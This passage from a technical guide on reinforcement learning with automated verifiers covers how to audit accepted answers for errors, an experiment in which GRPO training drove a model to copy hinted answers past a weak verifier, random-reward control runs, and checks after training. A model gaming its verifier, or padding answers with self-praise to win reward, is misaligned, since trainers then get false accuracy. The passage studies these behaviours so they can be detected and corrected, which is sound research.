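| 90% | 230 | 114 | 45 |
| 95% | 299 | 149 | 59 |
| 99% | 459 | 228 | 90 |

At two minutes each, 149 audits take about five hours. If the auditor misses one error in five, the detected error rate drops to 1.6% and the number of audits needed rises to 186.

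Finding an error is much easier than measuring how common errors are. If 3 of the 149 responses are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2.0%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.8%. The designer would need to audit about 590 responses at each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%.

The audited responses should come from different prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures on eight rollouts for the same prompt. If accepted errors are equally correlated, auditing all eight rollouts for 19 prompts gives 152 labels but only as much information as about 32 independent ones.

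Sampling where errors are likely reduces the number of audits needed. If all the errors are in the shortest tenth of the accepted responses, a 2% overall error rate means a 20% rate in that tenth, and auditing 14 of those responses is enough. Nobody knows in advance where the errors are, so a sensible plan combines a random sample with small extra samples of the shortest responses, the longest responses and the responses to the hardest problems.

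One audit before training isn't enough, because a stronger model may produce errors that are harder to catch. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them improved.

The next step is to check whether the errors share a pattern, since errors that do are the most harmful. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the damage tracked the advantage a trigger gave multiplied by how often it appeared at the start of training. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

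### Using audits to correct the run

Moya and colleagues also use audits to change the training. They use the audited errors to estimate the direction that makes accepted errors more likely, then subtract a multiple λ of that direction from the update.

Before any rescaling, this is equivalent to giving an accepted error a reward of 1 − λ instead of 1. With λ = 1, an accepted error gets 0, the same as a rejected answer. If the designer audits only a quarter of accepted responses, the penalty for each audited error must be multiplied by four, which makes its reward 1 − 4 = −3. The other accepted errors still get 1, so the average reward for an accepted error is 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 1 = 0. Auditing fewer responses gives the same average but noisier updates.

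Their full method, projected audit correction, first removes the part of the correction that would slow the rise in acceptance. If acceptance keeps rising and errors become rarer, correct responses must become more common. The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The verifier rejects no correct responses, and neither it nor the mix of prompts changes.
- Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps.
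- The audit labels are right, and the audits cover every kind of error the model produces.
- The correction stays strong enough to outweigh the pull toward errors.

The main experiment deliberately breaks some of these. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit result, and every prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then trained it for 20 rounds of 16 responses. These are averages over five seeds, in percent:

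| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 |
| GRPO with the projected correction, every accepted response audited | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| The same, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 |
| GRPO with the simple correction, every accepted response audited | 99.7 | 98.4 |
| The same, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 96.1 |

With a quarter of accepted responses audited, the projected correction needed only 72 audits per run. It improved the early rounds, reaching 85.0% correct after five rounds compared with 65.6% for the simple correction, but it didn't improve the final result.

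These conditions were unusually favourable because there was one main kind of error, a program labelled the audits perfectly, and 56% of accepted responses were wrong at the start. At an error rate of 2%, 72 audits would yield one or two errors, which is too few to estimate a direction. The method looks promising for a hack that is already common, but the designer would do better to fix the verifier if the hack is rare.

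### Control runs with random rewards

A rising held-out score still doesn't show that the reward caused the improvement. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math models with uninformative rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. On that model, a new reward that gained 25 points would be only 3.6 points better than a random one.

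This is surprising because a random reward gives an expected policy gradient of zero. If the reward r is independent of the response, the average of r · ∇log π is the average reward times the average of ∇log π. The average of ∇log π is zero because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1.

Part of the explanation is GRPO's clipping, which typically stops a token's probability from changing by more than 20% in one batch. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, so clipping never blocks an increase but still blocks large decreases. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes the result as a bias toward tokens that were already likely. It argues that MATH-500 was in Qwen2.5's earlier training data, so the likely tokens included memorised answers, and the new training only had to make the model present them in the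 right format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorisation and studies how such training activates memorised answers inside the model.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. It finds that clipping provides no useful signal and mainly makes the model's outputs less varied. It also finds that stronger models, including a distilled Llama model, gain more from random rewards. The Llama result is good evidence that memorisation by Qwen can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. The paper also notes that its training problems don't appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data, but this is a weaker argument because the memorisation claim is about the test problems.

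*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes the broader explanation that random updates can strengthen useful behaviour the model already shows in response to a prompt. In its experiments, two checkpoints trained on identical rollouts with identical random rewards changed by different amounts, so the size of the gain depends on the starting model. Memorised answers could be one such behaviour, so the explanations may be partly compatible.

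A designer can use the control without settling the dispute. It takes one extra run with the same model, prompts and number of steps, in which each rollout randomly receives a reward of 1 with a probability equal to the starting success rate. A run that rewards only format shows how much of the gain comes from presenting answers properly. To test a single bonus, the trainer can shuffle its values within each group of rollouts, which keeps their spread but breaks their link to behaviour. Using recently written or generated problems and a second model family reduces the risk that memorisation explains the result.

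### After the run

The designer should compare samples from before and after training, including accepted, rejected, very short and very long responses. Counting suspicious features helps reveal changes that are hard to see in any one response. Bhaskar and colleagues counted them in their chat models trained without the planted bonus. Training made the thinking model 21.7 percentage points more likely to praise its own response, compared with 11.4 for the non-thinking model. It also added 6.8 bullet points per response in the non-thinking model, compared with 3.1 in the thinking model.

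A second evaluation should use a different extractor from training. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 55% with the training extractor, but only from 54% to 56% with a more tolerant one. Then 13 of the 15 points came from presenting answers in a form the training extractor could read. Such differences are realistic. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers in rewritten form.

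The last check is to remove one bonus at a time. A reward with correctness and three bonuses needs four runs, one with the full reward and three that each leave out one bonus. The other weights should stay the same, unlike in Pradipta's comparison, where several things changed at once. If held-out accuracy is no lower without a bonus, and the bonus serves no other purpose, the designer should drop it.

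These comparisons need enough test problems and more than one seed. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the evaluation used 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 problems and 2.2 with 500, so the smaller test can't reliably detect the effect of most bonuses.
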